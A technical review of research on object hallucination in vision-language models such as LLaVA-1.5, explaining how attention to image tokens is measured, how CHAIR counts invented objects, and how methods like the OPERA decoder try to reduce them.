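# Attention to image tokens as a signal of object hallucination in vision-language models

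## How a vision-language model attends to an image, and how invented objects are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image as well as text and replies in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and describe surroundings to users with poor sight. The models sometimes mention an object that is not in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows only a plate of broccoli. Researchers call this object hallucination. In plainer terms, the fork is an invented object and the broccoli is a real object.

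Since 2023, one line of research has looked for a warning sign of invented objects in the model's attention weights, which measure how much each new word draws on each part of the input. If the weights on the image are lower when the model writes "fork" than when it writes "broccoli", a program could flag "fork" without any outside check. It is much harder to determine whether low attention to the image causes the mistake or only tends to accompany it. The answer depends partly on what an attention weight is and partly on how researchers decide that an object is invented.

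### From a photograph to a caption

Much of the early work used LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from the vision encoder CLIP, the language model Vicuna and a small two-layer network that connects them. They used only public training data, and the larger version took about a day to train on eight graphics processors, which probably helps explain why so many groups adopted it. The model is old now, but researchers still test on it.

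Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman on the phone and asks for a description. The encoder takes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels, divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces one vector for each (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The connecting network converts these vectors into 576 image tokens, in the form the language model uses for words. Each token represents one patch, although the encoder has also mixed in some information from the rest of the picture.

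The language model then receives a single sequence. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5 this sequence starts with a system prompt (text that sets the model's general behaviour), followed by the image tokens and then the user's request. The model writes the caption at the end of the sequence, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the caption, and runs again on the longer sequence. Under "greedy" decoding, it always adds the most probable token.

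The model's own words become part of its input. Once it has written "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a", that text makes "bench" a likely next word, whether or not the photograph shows one. This tendency to favour the usual continuation is called the language prior.

### Attention weights

Inside the language model the tokens pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the version of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each pick up different relations between tokens. The mechanism comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ so far, and converts the results into weights with the softmax function:

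$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A mask keeps later tokens out of this sum, so information flows only from left to right. A weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters the sum, but not what that vector contains.

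The softmax denominator makes the attention weights in each head sum to 1, so the image's share falls whenever the text's share rises. Suppose the exponentials in one head add up to 30 for the 576 image tokens and 70 for all the text tokens, which gives the image 0.30 of the attention. If the caption then grows by tokens whose exponentials add up to 20 and the other exponentials stay the same, the image's share drops to 30/120, or 0.25, even though the query matches the picture exactly as well as before.

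Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the image's share a name, the visual attention ratio (VAR). For a generated token $y$, in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, it is the sum of the weights on the $n$ image tokens:

$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

"Image attention" is a simpler name for the same quantity. In that definition, the weights come from the step that produces the word, when the last token in the sequence is still the one before it, so the image attention of "bench" is measured at the position that predicts "bench". Every word has one such value for each head in each layer, and researchers have to choose which values to average or add up. SVAR, the best-known detector score of this type, averages the values over heads and adds them up over a range of middle layers.

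Values from different models cannot be compared directly either, because the sum covers 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 32 in MiniGPT-4, another model that Jiang and colleagues studied.

Attention sinks are tokens that draw a great deal of attention while carrying little information about the content. LLaVA-1.5 has them in its system prompt. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recorded how the 7-billion-parameter version divides its attention while responding to 1,000 image-text pairs. Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average, but from the third layer onwards the system prompt received 85% of all attention, and a system prompt token received 472 times as much as an image token. They propose that a few "anchor" tokens collect information from the rest of the input in the early layers, and that the model reads it from there.

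The system prompt's tokens cannot carry information about the picture. They come before the image, and the mask stops them from attending to anything after them, so their vectors are the same whichever photograph the user uploads. On these averages, everything else, including the image, shares the remaining 15% of the attention.

Attention weights show which tokens a head draws from. To see what a token's vector holds, researchers often use the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It passes a vector from an intermediate layer through the model's output layer and reads off the most probable word. Jiang and colleagues applied it to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. In the example they show, the words had little to do with the image patches until about layer 18 and matched them in layers 19 to 26. An unrelated word is only weak evidence that a vector lacks information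 about the image. Training fits the output layer to vectors from the last layer, so an earlier vector may hold that information in a form that the lens misses.

### Counting invented objects

The standard count is older than the models in question. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised it for an earlier generation of captioning systems and named it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms:

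$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) reads CHAIR_I as the probability that an object in a generated caption is invented.

The procedure relies on COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined every object from 80 categories and written reference captions. A program splits the generated caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule for compounds keeps "hot dog" from being counted as a dog. An object counts as real if it appears in either the outlines or the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources inflated the hallucination rates. Annotators outlined dining tables,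 for instance, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, and their captions leave out much of what a photograph shows.

They illustrate the count with two systems that captioned the same photograph:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Invented | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. | person, cell phone, bench | bench | 1/3 = 33% | 100% |
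| A woman is talking on a cell phone. | person, cell phone | none | 0% | 0% |

If one system had written both captions, its CHAIR_I would be 20%, because one of the five objects mentioned is invented. Its CHAIR_S would be 50%, because one of the two captions contains an invented object.

CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so a caption that names only one obvious object gets the best possible score, zero. Jiang and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which falls when a caption leaves objects out. Caption length also affects CHAIR, because a longer caption gives the model more chances to name an object that isn't there. On 500 COCO images, Jiang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding had a CHAIR_S of 23.8% when they stopped it at 64 tokens and 53.0% when they allowed 512. The extra chances cannot fully explain the increase, because CHAIR_I, which is measured per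 object mention, also rose from 8.0% to 15.6%.

Researchers studying attention also use CHAIR to label each object word in a caption as real or invented, then compare attention between the two groups. Faulty labels are a bigger concern in this use. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. CHAIR matches strings and ignores context, so it counts the colour "orange" as a fruit. If a caption of an empty park says it would be a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR labels "people" as an invented object. It could do the same with "cat" if a caption quotes a shirt that reads "cat in the house". CHAIR also can't tell one person from two, so it misses a second person added to the caption of a photograph of one. It misses invented lamps and trees too, because neither is among its 80 categories.

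Some of these errors could make attention look like a better signal of hallucination than it is. When a model writes "people" in a remark about hypothetical visitors, it has little reason to attend to the image, because the word refers to nothing in the photograph. If CHAIR then labels the word as invented, it looks like another case of low attention accompanying hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues removed "orange" from their main analyses after a manual check showed that two of their models mostly used it for the colour. They report that their conclusions were the same when they included the word, and when they used labels that take context into account.

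### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every object word a score. Two measures are standard for evaluating how well the scores separate invented objects from real ones, and neither requires choosing a cut-off.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose the detector treats low image attention as suspicious, and the attention values are 0.25 for "woman" and 0.20 for "phone", which are real, and 0.10 for "bench", which is invented. The bench has a lower value than both real objects, so AUROC is 100%. If the value for "phone" were 0.08, the detector would rank only one of the two pairs correctly, and AUROC would be 50%, the expected result of guessing.

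AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which class is treated as positive, the one the detector is meant to find. Precision is the share of flagged words that belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class that the detector flags. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a precision equal to the positive class's share of the data at any cut-off, so the chance-level AUPRC is higher when the positive class is more common.

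Papers on this subject have chosen differently. Jiang and colleagues took real objects as positive. Their 2,000 captions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 invented object words, so guessing would give about 70%. Chen, Yang and colleagues took invented objects as positive. Both tested SVAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Study | Positive class | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | real objects | 74% | 88% | 70% |
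| Chen, Yang and colleagues | invented objects | 81.1% | 51.9% | 25.1% |

The detector had a higher AUROC in the second test but a far lower AUPRC. The samples differ somewhat, since Chen, Yang and colleagues used 5,000 images and scored only the first mention of each object, but most of the gap in AUPRC comes from which class was treated as positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but an AUPRC of 88% can be impressive or mediocre depending on which class is positive.

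All of this work needs access to the inside of the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues separate "white box" detectors, which read attention weights or hidden vectors, from "black box" detectors, which use only the text or the output probabilities. Researchers have to run a model on their own machines to get its attention weights, so the evidence is restricted to models whose developers have released the model weights. Chen, Yang and colleagues' 2026 study covered several of these, including LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. They tested only the smaller open models because they had limited computing power, and they caution that frontier models may invent objects at different rates.

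## Attention to the image as a caption gets longer

As a vision-language model writes a caption, the image's share of its attention falls. In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) plotted how LLaVA divides each new token's attention among the image, the user's instruction, the caption so far and two single tokens that tend to act as attention sinks. The image always took up 576 tokens and the instruction 21, so only the caption grew. The image received little attention for its number of tokens, and the researchers concluded that this kind of captioning is more like text completion than continuous attention to a picture.

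Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 3,000 photographs from DOCCI, a dataset with long, detailed reference descriptions. At layer 20, averaging over heads, they summed the attention weights from each new token to the image and to the text (the instruction and the caption so far), then averaged these totals at each caption length. As the caption grew, the image's share fell and the text's share rose. They call the drop sharp, but they show it only as a curve and don't give a number for its size.

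Jung and colleagues' curve covers every token the model wrote, not just object words. LLaVA-1.5 often ends a caption with a remark about mood. In one of their examples, the caption for a photograph of a skier ends with a sentence about the adventure and excitement the skier adds to the scene. The model can write a word like "excitement" with little information from the image, so part of the fall in attention may come from what it tends to write about late in a caption. A curve for object words alone would help separate this effect from that of caption length.

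Jung and colleagues also looked at where on the image the attention went. For the skier photograph, they rescaled the image's weights to sum to 1 at every step, which removes the fall in the total. Early in the caption, the weights were on the relevant parts of the picture. Later they shifted towards patches unrelated to the current word, often the same few each time. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the attention gets noisier as well as weaker.

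### Text inertia

If a model draws less and less on the image, its own earlier words may be enough to produce an invented object. Liu and colleagues tested this on three models' captions of COCO photographs. They used CHAIR to find the invented objects, cut each caption just before the invented word, and had the model continue from only the instruction and the remaining text, without the image. GPT-4 then judged whether the same object or a synonym appeared in the first ten new tokens. In a sample of 500, this happened for a substantial proportion of the invented objects. Liu and colleagues named the effect "text inertia".

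Suppose a model's caption describes a plate of broccoli on a table next to a knife and a "fork", but the photograph shows no fork. Without the image, the model still has the text "next to a knife and a", and it writes "fork" again.

This shows that the text alone can produce the invented word. It doesn't show that the model ignored the image the first time, because the image might have favoured "fork" too, for instance if it showed a laid table. The caption also carries a good deal of information about the scene, because the model wrote it with the image in its input.

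The larger gap is that Liu and colleagues ran the test only on invented objects. A model would probably reproduce many real objects without the image too, because "fork" is a likely continuation whether or not the photograph contains a fork. If it reproduced 60% of the invented objects and 60% of the real ones, text inertia would mean only that captions are predictable. A clearly higher rate for invented objects would tie the effect to mistakes.

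### Invented objects in longer captions

Longer captions contain more invented objects, but CHAIR_S would rise with length even if the model never became less reliable. Suppose each object mention has a probability $p$ of naming an invented object, independently of the others. The chance that a caption with $n$ mentions contains at least one invention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 8%, a caption with three mentions has a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated object, and a caption with nine has a 53% chance. These figures are close to the 23.8% and 53.0% that Jiang and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a short and a long length limit, so tripling the number of mentions at a constant error rate could account for the whole rise in CHAIR_S.

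But the error rate also rose, and the change in CHAIR_I from 8.0% to 15.6% understates how unreliable the later mentions are. Greedy decoding always produces the same text for the same input, so the 64-token caption is the opening of the longer one. If the two runs used the same images and half of all object mentions came after the cut, about 23% of the later mentions would have to be wrong to bring the average up to 15.6%. If only a third came after the cut, about 31% of them would have to be wrong.

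Researchers who propose a method for reducing object hallucination have to check that it doesn't just shorten the captions. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) reports CHAIR at limits of 64 and 512 tokens and calls the difference substantial. *SAKED* (2026) uses limits of 64, 256 and 512. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a version of the model with extra training had a CHAIR_S of 26.5% on 400 images, against 37.0% for the original. Its captions were also less than half as long, with an average length of 27.6 against 61.1. The paper also includes a comparison at fixed limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. A limit shortens long captions but doesn't lengthen short ones, so it can only partly correct for a model that stops early.

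LLaVA-1.5 is less reliable late in a caption, but a better model can write longer captions and hallucinate less. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that captions from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, were twice as long on average as those from LLaVA-1.5-7B (166 against 83). LLaVA-NeXT-8B had a lower CHAIR_I (8.0% against 14.2%) and a lower CHAIR_S (29.6% against 49.4%).

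Two models can also have similar scores on one form of CHAIR and very different scores on the other. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL had nearly the same CHAIR_I, 8.4% and 8.9%, but a CHAIR_S of 35.2% and 53.6%. By the formula above, this gap would fit captions with about five object mentions for the smaller model and eight for the larger. LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost the same CHAIR_S as the larger Qwen model, 53.8%, but a higher CHAIR_I, 14.7%.

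### Why the image's share falls

The simplest explanation is dilution, in which each added text token increases the softmax denominator and so reduces the image's share of attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponential in the softmax is 1 for each of 576 image tokens and 5 for each of 40 prompt tokens. The image then gets 576 out of 776, or 74%. If each generated token also has a value of 5, the image's share falls to 45% after 100 generated tokens and 32% after 200.

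An attention sink softens the effect. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with one extra token whose exponential is 2,000:

| Generated tokens | Image's share | Image's share with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 45% | 18% |
| 200 | 32% | 15% |

Over 200 tokens, the image loses more than half of its share of attention without the sink but only about a quarter with it, because the caption then takes most of its attention from the sink. Sink strength varies across real heads, so dilution alone could make the image's share fall steeply in one head and gradually in another.

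Jung and colleagues argue that the growing number of text tokens cannot fully explain their curve, because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens. But in the calculation, the image's share of attention falls from 74% to 32% after 200 generated tokens, even though there are still 576 image tokens and only 240 text tokens, because each text token has five times the value of an image token. To rule out dilution, they would need the values before the softmax, which show whether image tokens score lower as the caption grows.

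Their skier example is better evidence that something besides dilution is happening. Dilution divides every image weight by the same number, so it wouldn't change the pattern over the picture once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, but the pattern did change. Some change is normal because the query changes with every word, but dilution doesn't explain a drift towards the same irrelevant patches.

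The same arithmetic may also apply to models that write long reasoning before they answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning in the invented example, the image's share would drop to about 5%. This is an extrapolation, since Jung and colleagues capped captions at 512 tokens. The calculation also holds the scores fixed, whereas a model trained to reason about pictures might learn to give image tokens higher scores when it needs them.

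A second explanation is that the image gets farther from the token being generated. LLaVA-1.5 and many other models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For a single pair of dimensions holding identical vectors of length 1, the product at distance $d$ is $\cos(\theta d)$, where $\theta$ is the angle per position. A model uses many such pairs with different angles, and the sum of their products tends to shrink with distance, though unevenly. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes near the start of the sequence, so after 200 generated tokens its first patch is almost 800 positions away.

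Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenPenalty*, blame this for what they call positional information decay, and they report it in Qwen2-VL as well as LLaVA-1.5. They model the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ as

$$a_{i,j} = a_{i,j}(0)\, e^{-\gamma |i - j|}$$

where $a_{i,j}(0)$ is the weight without any effect of position and $\gamma$ sets the speed of the decay. The exponential is a modelling assumption. It has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to test it: when the caption grows by 100 tokens, the formula multiplies every image weight by the same factor, $e^{-100\gamma}$. Dilution also shrinks all image weights by one common factor, so a curve of the image's total share cannot tell the two explanations apart.

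One way to separate the effect of distance from that of token count is to renumber the positions without changing the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes a model that does this, CCA-LLaVA, which changes the position scheme of LLaVA-1.5. Its CHAIR_S was 43.0%, against 51.0% for the baseline, and its captions were only slightly shorter (an average length of 96.6 against 102.2). This fits the distance explanation, but the comparison covers only hallucination rates, so it doesn't show whether attention to the image held up better in the longer captions.

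Zhang and colleagues' own method, TokenTruth, lowered CHAIR_S to 38.0%, but it is hard to count this as support for their diagnosis. As they describe it, the method subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with distance, which would further lower the scores of the distant image tokens. In the code they print, a clamp sets the distance to zero for every earlier token, so the penalty would have no effect. Some other part of the method presumably produced the improvement.

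Summary tokens, such as full stops that later tokens attend to heavily, are a third possibility, and they speed up dilution. If five of the first 100 generated tokens in the invented example are full stops with a value of 100 each, the image's share after 100 tokens is 33% instead of 45%, about the same as after 200 ordinary tokens.

*AdaIAT*, by Zhong, He and colleagues, found that real object words tended to give more attention to the generated text than invented ones did. This complicates an idea that all three explanations could suggest, that models invent objects because the caption crowds out the image. If crowding were the cause, invented words should give more attention to the generated text. Jiang and colleagues had found that real object words also give more attention to the image in the middle layers. Attention weights sum to 1, so if both findings hold in the same layers, invented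 words must give more attention to the remaining tokens, mainly the system prompt and the user's instruction.

### Context instead of length

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues dispute that length itself causes the late errors. They do find that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of a response. This held for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 COCO images, with each object word's position divided by the length of the response.

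They then changed the model's input in two ways. In one, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area and annotated it again. In the other, they kept the full photograph, added two sentences describing it to the prompt, and asked the model for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the responses in both cases. In one example, a street scene, the invented object appeared at word 58 of the original response and at words 32 and 33 of the two altered ones.

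They attribute this to the model running out of things to describe. A detailed caption has to be complete without repeating itself, so once the model has mentioned the objects it recognises easily, it fills the remaining space with objects that usually go with them. The model reaches this point sooner when the image is cropped or the prompt already describes some of the objects, because fewer are left to mention.

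A longer prompt also makes the whole sequence longer, which could make inventions appear earlier by diluting attention or adding distance from the image. The supplement to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* describes a control in which every prompt had four sentences. Zero, one or two of them described the picture, and the rest were padding. Inventions still came earlier when more of the sentences described the picture. For a photograph of a boat on a lake, the first one came at word 37 with no description, word 34 with one sentence and word 14 with two.

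These experiments are good evidence that length isn't the only cause, but they don't rule out an effect of length, since none of them keeps the context fixed and varies only the length. The first pair of experiments also used just 50 images, because the crops had to be annotated again by hand. Dividing by the length of the response can also mislead. If a changed prompt leads to longer responses, an object invented at the same word gets an earlier relative position. The examples with word counts suggest a real shift, but they are single cases.

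Zheng and colleagues gave the model five differently worded requests for each image and counted how often the same invented object came back. On average, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five responses. The rest recurred even though the preceding text differed, so text inertia can't be the whole explanation for them. Something in the image, such as a dining table that makes chairs likely, seems to help produce them.

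If Zheng and colleagues are right, attention to the image could fall as a result of the same process that produces late errors. Once a model has described the objects it can recognise, the image has less to add to the caption, so attention to it might fall, while the demand for more text leads the model to invent objects. Their experiments can't settle this, because they track where invented objects occur and not how the image's share of attention changes with the context.

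They do compare token position and image attention as warning signs. The table gives the AUROC of each on the three models:

| Model | Relative position | Image attention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.7% | 44.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.1% | 57.3% |

The result for LLaVA-1.5 is below chance, while Jiang and colleagues got 74% on the same model by summing image attention over layers 5 to 18. Zheng and colleagues define their measure as the image's share of total attention, so the choice of layers could explain much of the difference. Relative position did about equally well on all three models, even though it uses no information about the image or the word. Since image attention falls with position, some of the accuracy of a detector based on it may come from position alone.

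## Columns of attention on summary tokens and the OPERA decoder

When a growing caption draws attention away from the image, that attention doesn't spread evenly over the caption's words. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted the attention weights among generated tokens as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each earlier token it attends to. Some columns stood out as vertical stripes, which they called a columnar pattern, because token after token gave a large weight to the same earlier token. These earlier tokens often had little content of their own, such as full stops and quotation marks.

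Huang and colleagues counted hallucinations per 100 images for four models (InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra) and found that they often started within ten tokens after a column of attention. In one example, InstructBLIP describes a skateboarder jumping over a tree trunk, and the attention map continues past a full stop into a new sentence about two parked cars.

To interpret that count, we also need to know how many real objects come within ten tokens of a stripe. Huang and colleagues print a LLaVA-1.5 caption about a surfer that has 73 words after its first full stop, and 40 of them are among the first ten words of a sentence. If every full stop produced a stripe, more than half of those 73 words would be near one, whether they were right or wrong.

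### The summary-token hypothesis

Huang and colleagues propose that the model uses these tokens as summaries. A full stop collects information from the tokens before it, and later tokens get that information by attending to the full stop. This agrees with research on text-only language models, which gather information on a few "anchor tokens" in their early layers and base their predictions on those tokens in the later ones. LLaVA-1.5's system prompt comes before the image, so only anchors after the image, such as a full stop in the caption, can hold information about it in their vectors.

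On this account, a summary token's single vector cannot hold everything in a photograph. The image tokens are at the start of the sequence, and as the caption grows, information about them loses detail as it passes through one summary token after another. Later tokens attend mostly to the nearest summary token and too little to the image. The model then fills in missing details from its language prior, writing "cars", for instance, because the previous sentence mentions a road.

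A stripe in the attention map shows that later tokens attend heavily to the full stop, but not that the full stop's vector contains a summary. Every later token can also still attend to the image tokens, so a poor summary would matter only if later tokens stopped drawing enough from the image. The map covers only generated tokens, so it can't show whether they did.

To test the hypothesis, Huang and colleagues had the four models caption 5,000 randomly chosen COCO images. They split the long responses at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. Both forms of CHAIR rose from the early pieces to the later ones. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that more summary tokens lead to more hallucinations.

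But the number of summary tokens also rises as the caption gets longer. If most summary tokens are full stops, the fifth piece is roughly the fifth sentence, and anything that makes later sentences less reliable would produce the same curve. One possible cause, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is that the model runs out of objects it can easily recognise. The later pieces also come only from longer captions, which may describe more crowded photographs.

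Separating the effect of summary tokens from that of token position would require comparing captions at the same position. Suppose one caption reaches token 60 in two long sentences and another in four short ones. If summary tokens cause hallucinations, the next object mentioned should be less reliable in the second caption. The test on 5,000 images doesn't make that comparison.

### How the decoder penalises a stripe

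Huang and colleagues used this observation to build a decoder, also called OPERA. A decoder is a procedure for choosing the model's words, and this one needs no extra training. It starts from beam search, which keeps several partial captions at once, extends each with several likely tokens, and keeps the extended captions with the best total scores. OPERA keeps five captions and considers five next tokens for each, so it compares 25 candidates at every step.

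For each candidate, OPERA uses the attention weights within a window of the most recent generated tokens, excluding the image and the prompt. The conference version of *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) labels the weights as coming from the model's last layer. For each pair of tokens, the decoder takes the largest weight from any attention head. It then renormalises the weights and multiplies them by a scaling factor $\sigma$ of 50, because the raw values are small.

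The next step is to multiply the scaled weights down each column. If $a_{i,j}$ is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ and the candidate is token $t$, the score is the largest of these column products:

$$\phi = \max_j \prod_{i=j}^{t} \sigma\, a_{i,j}$$

The decoder subtracts $\alpha\phi$ from the candidate's logit, the model's raw score for a token before the softmax turns it into a probability. The penalty weight $\alpha$ defaults to 1. The decoder has to calculate the penalty separately for each candidate, since subtracting the same number from all of them would leave their probabilities unchanged.

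Suppose the caption so far is "A plate of broccoli sits on a table. Next to" and one candidate for the next word is "it". The table shows invented attention weights for a window of four tokens:

| Attending token | to "." | to "Next" | to "to" | to "it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.02 | | | |
| Next | 0.04 | 0.02 | | |
| to | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | |
| it | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Product after scaling by 50** | **6** | **0.25** | **1.5** | **1** |

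The column under the full stop gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, the highest product, so the candidate "it" has a penalty of 6. If another candidate, "the", has the same weights except that it gives the full stop only 0.01, its full-stop column gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is still the highest product.

If the logits are 12 for "it" and 10.5 for "the", their probabilities without the penalty are 82% and 18%, counting only these two words. The penalty lowers the logits to 6 and 8.5, which changes the probabilities to 8% and 92%. OPERA then picks "the", which depends less on the full stop. The penalty is calculated without using the image.

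Because the score is a product, a long-lasting stripe can make it very large. With a scaling factor of 50, each weight above 0.02 raises the product and each weight below 0.02 lowers it. If 16 tokens in a row each give the full stop a weight of 0.1, the product is $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion. A decoder that followed the formula literally would then come close to ruling out candidates that continue the stripe. This might explain why the penalty weight mattered so little in Huang and colleagues' tests. As $\alpha$ varied from 0.1 to 10, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S stayed between 44.6% and 47.6%, with no clear trend.

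### Rolling back to the summary token

A stripe becomes visible only after several tokens have attended to the same place, and by then the model may already have mentioned an object that isn't in the image. All the candidates may also have the same stripe, in which case the penalty can't separate them. OPERA therefore has a second mechanism that deletes some of the text already generated.

At every step the decoder records which column has the highest product. If the same column has had the highest product at least 15 times in the recent steps, the decoder treats that column's token as a summary token, goes back to it, and picks a different word to follow it. In the invented window, the full stop has the highest product after each of the four tokens. With a threshold of 4 instead of 15, the decoder would delete "Next to it" and start the sentence with a word other than "Next".

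To avoid an endless loop, the decoder allows at most five rollbacks to the same token. After that, it goes back one position further. Later rollbacks can't return to an earlier point than previous ones did.

The score doesn't measure attention to the image. If the image's share of attention rose, the weights on the caption might fall and lower the score, but a rise in the system prompt's share would have the same effect. Renormalising the window may remove even this indirect link. OPERA searches for captions with weaker stripes without changing any attention weights. A lower hallucination rate therefore shows that weaker stripes go with fewer hallucinations, which could be true even if the stripes don't cause them.

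The captions in Huang and colleagues' paper suggest one way this might happen. With beam search, LLaVA-1.5 describes a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal and then lists "a few other items on the table", including a bottle, a cup and a book. With OPERA, it keeps describing the food. In the surfing example, beam search adds other people in the water, while OPERA adds a sentence about the size of the waves. A decoder that discourages the model from starting a sentence about background objects would lower the CHAIR score even if the model's attention to the image did not change.

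### Results

Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on 500 COCO images with limits of 64 and 512 generated tokens. The table gives CHAIR_S at each limit:

| Model | Beam search, 64 | OPERA, 64 | Beam search, 512 | OPERA, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.4% | 16.6% | 55.6% | 46.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.6% | 22.6% | 30.6% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 48.8% | 44.6% |
| Shikra | 20.2% | 14.2% | 50.4% | 36.2% |

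(The formulas for the two forms of CHAIR are swapped in the 2023 version, but the reported numbers fit the standard definitions.)

OPERA had a lower CHAIR_S than beam search in every case, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On LLaVA-1.5 with the longer limit, OPERA scored 44.6% and greedy decoding 45.0%, a difference of two captions in 500. OPERA's advantage over greedy decoding was clearer in CHAIR_I, at 12.8% against 14.7%. Jiang and colleagues reran the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got a larger improvement in CHAIR_S, from 55.6% with beam search to 45.6% with OPERA.

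If summary tokens cause hallucinations by accumulating, the decoder should help most in long captions, which contain more summary tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, it made a relative cut in CHAIR_S of 24% at the short limit and 9% at the long one. The relative cut was also larger at the short limit for InstructBLIP and slightly larger for Shikra. Only MiniGPT-4 had a larger relative cut at the long limit. These results give the hypothesis little support, but they don't refute it, because a long caption has more chances to contain a hallucination even after the decoder has removed some.

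The comparison is also noisy. With scaling factors of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S was 46.9%, 47.8%, 44.6%, 47.5% and 44.5%. These swings of about three points are close in size to the 4.2-point gain over beam search. The default setting has exactly the same scores in these tuning tests as in the main comparison, so Huang and colleagues probably chose the settings on the images they used for the final test.

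Most of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalty alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 45.2%, and adding rollback lowered it to 44.6%. Rollback helped Shikra more, lowering its CHAIR_S from 41.8% to 36.2%. InstructBLIP did better when rollback was rarer. Its CHAIR_S fell from 52.0% to 41.8% as Huang and colleagues raised the threshold from 5 to 25, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that text after a persistent stripe is usually worth deleting.

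OPERA helped little with short answers. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score rose from 84.9 to 85.4. Huang and colleagues expected this, because answers of fewer than ten tokens are too short for a stripe to form. They also acknowledge that the decoder can't fix errors in perception, such as confusing objects of similar shape, and that it may find no good alternative when the language prior is very strong.

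### From summaries to sinks

Huang and colleagues describe the full stop both as carrying limited information and as summarizing everything before it. These descriptions suggest different remedies. If the full stop holds a poor summary, the model should rely on it less. If it is an attention sink with almost no content, the attention on it may be surplus that has to go somewhere because the softmax weights sum to 1.

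Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intervening Anchor Token* that concentrated attention is partly useful. If every token attended equally to all the others, every token would receive the same mixture, and over many layers their vectors would become indistinguishable. Concentrating attention on a few anchor tokens prevents this. They attribute hallucination to "over-propagation", in which a few anchors spread their information too widely and the model neglects the image.

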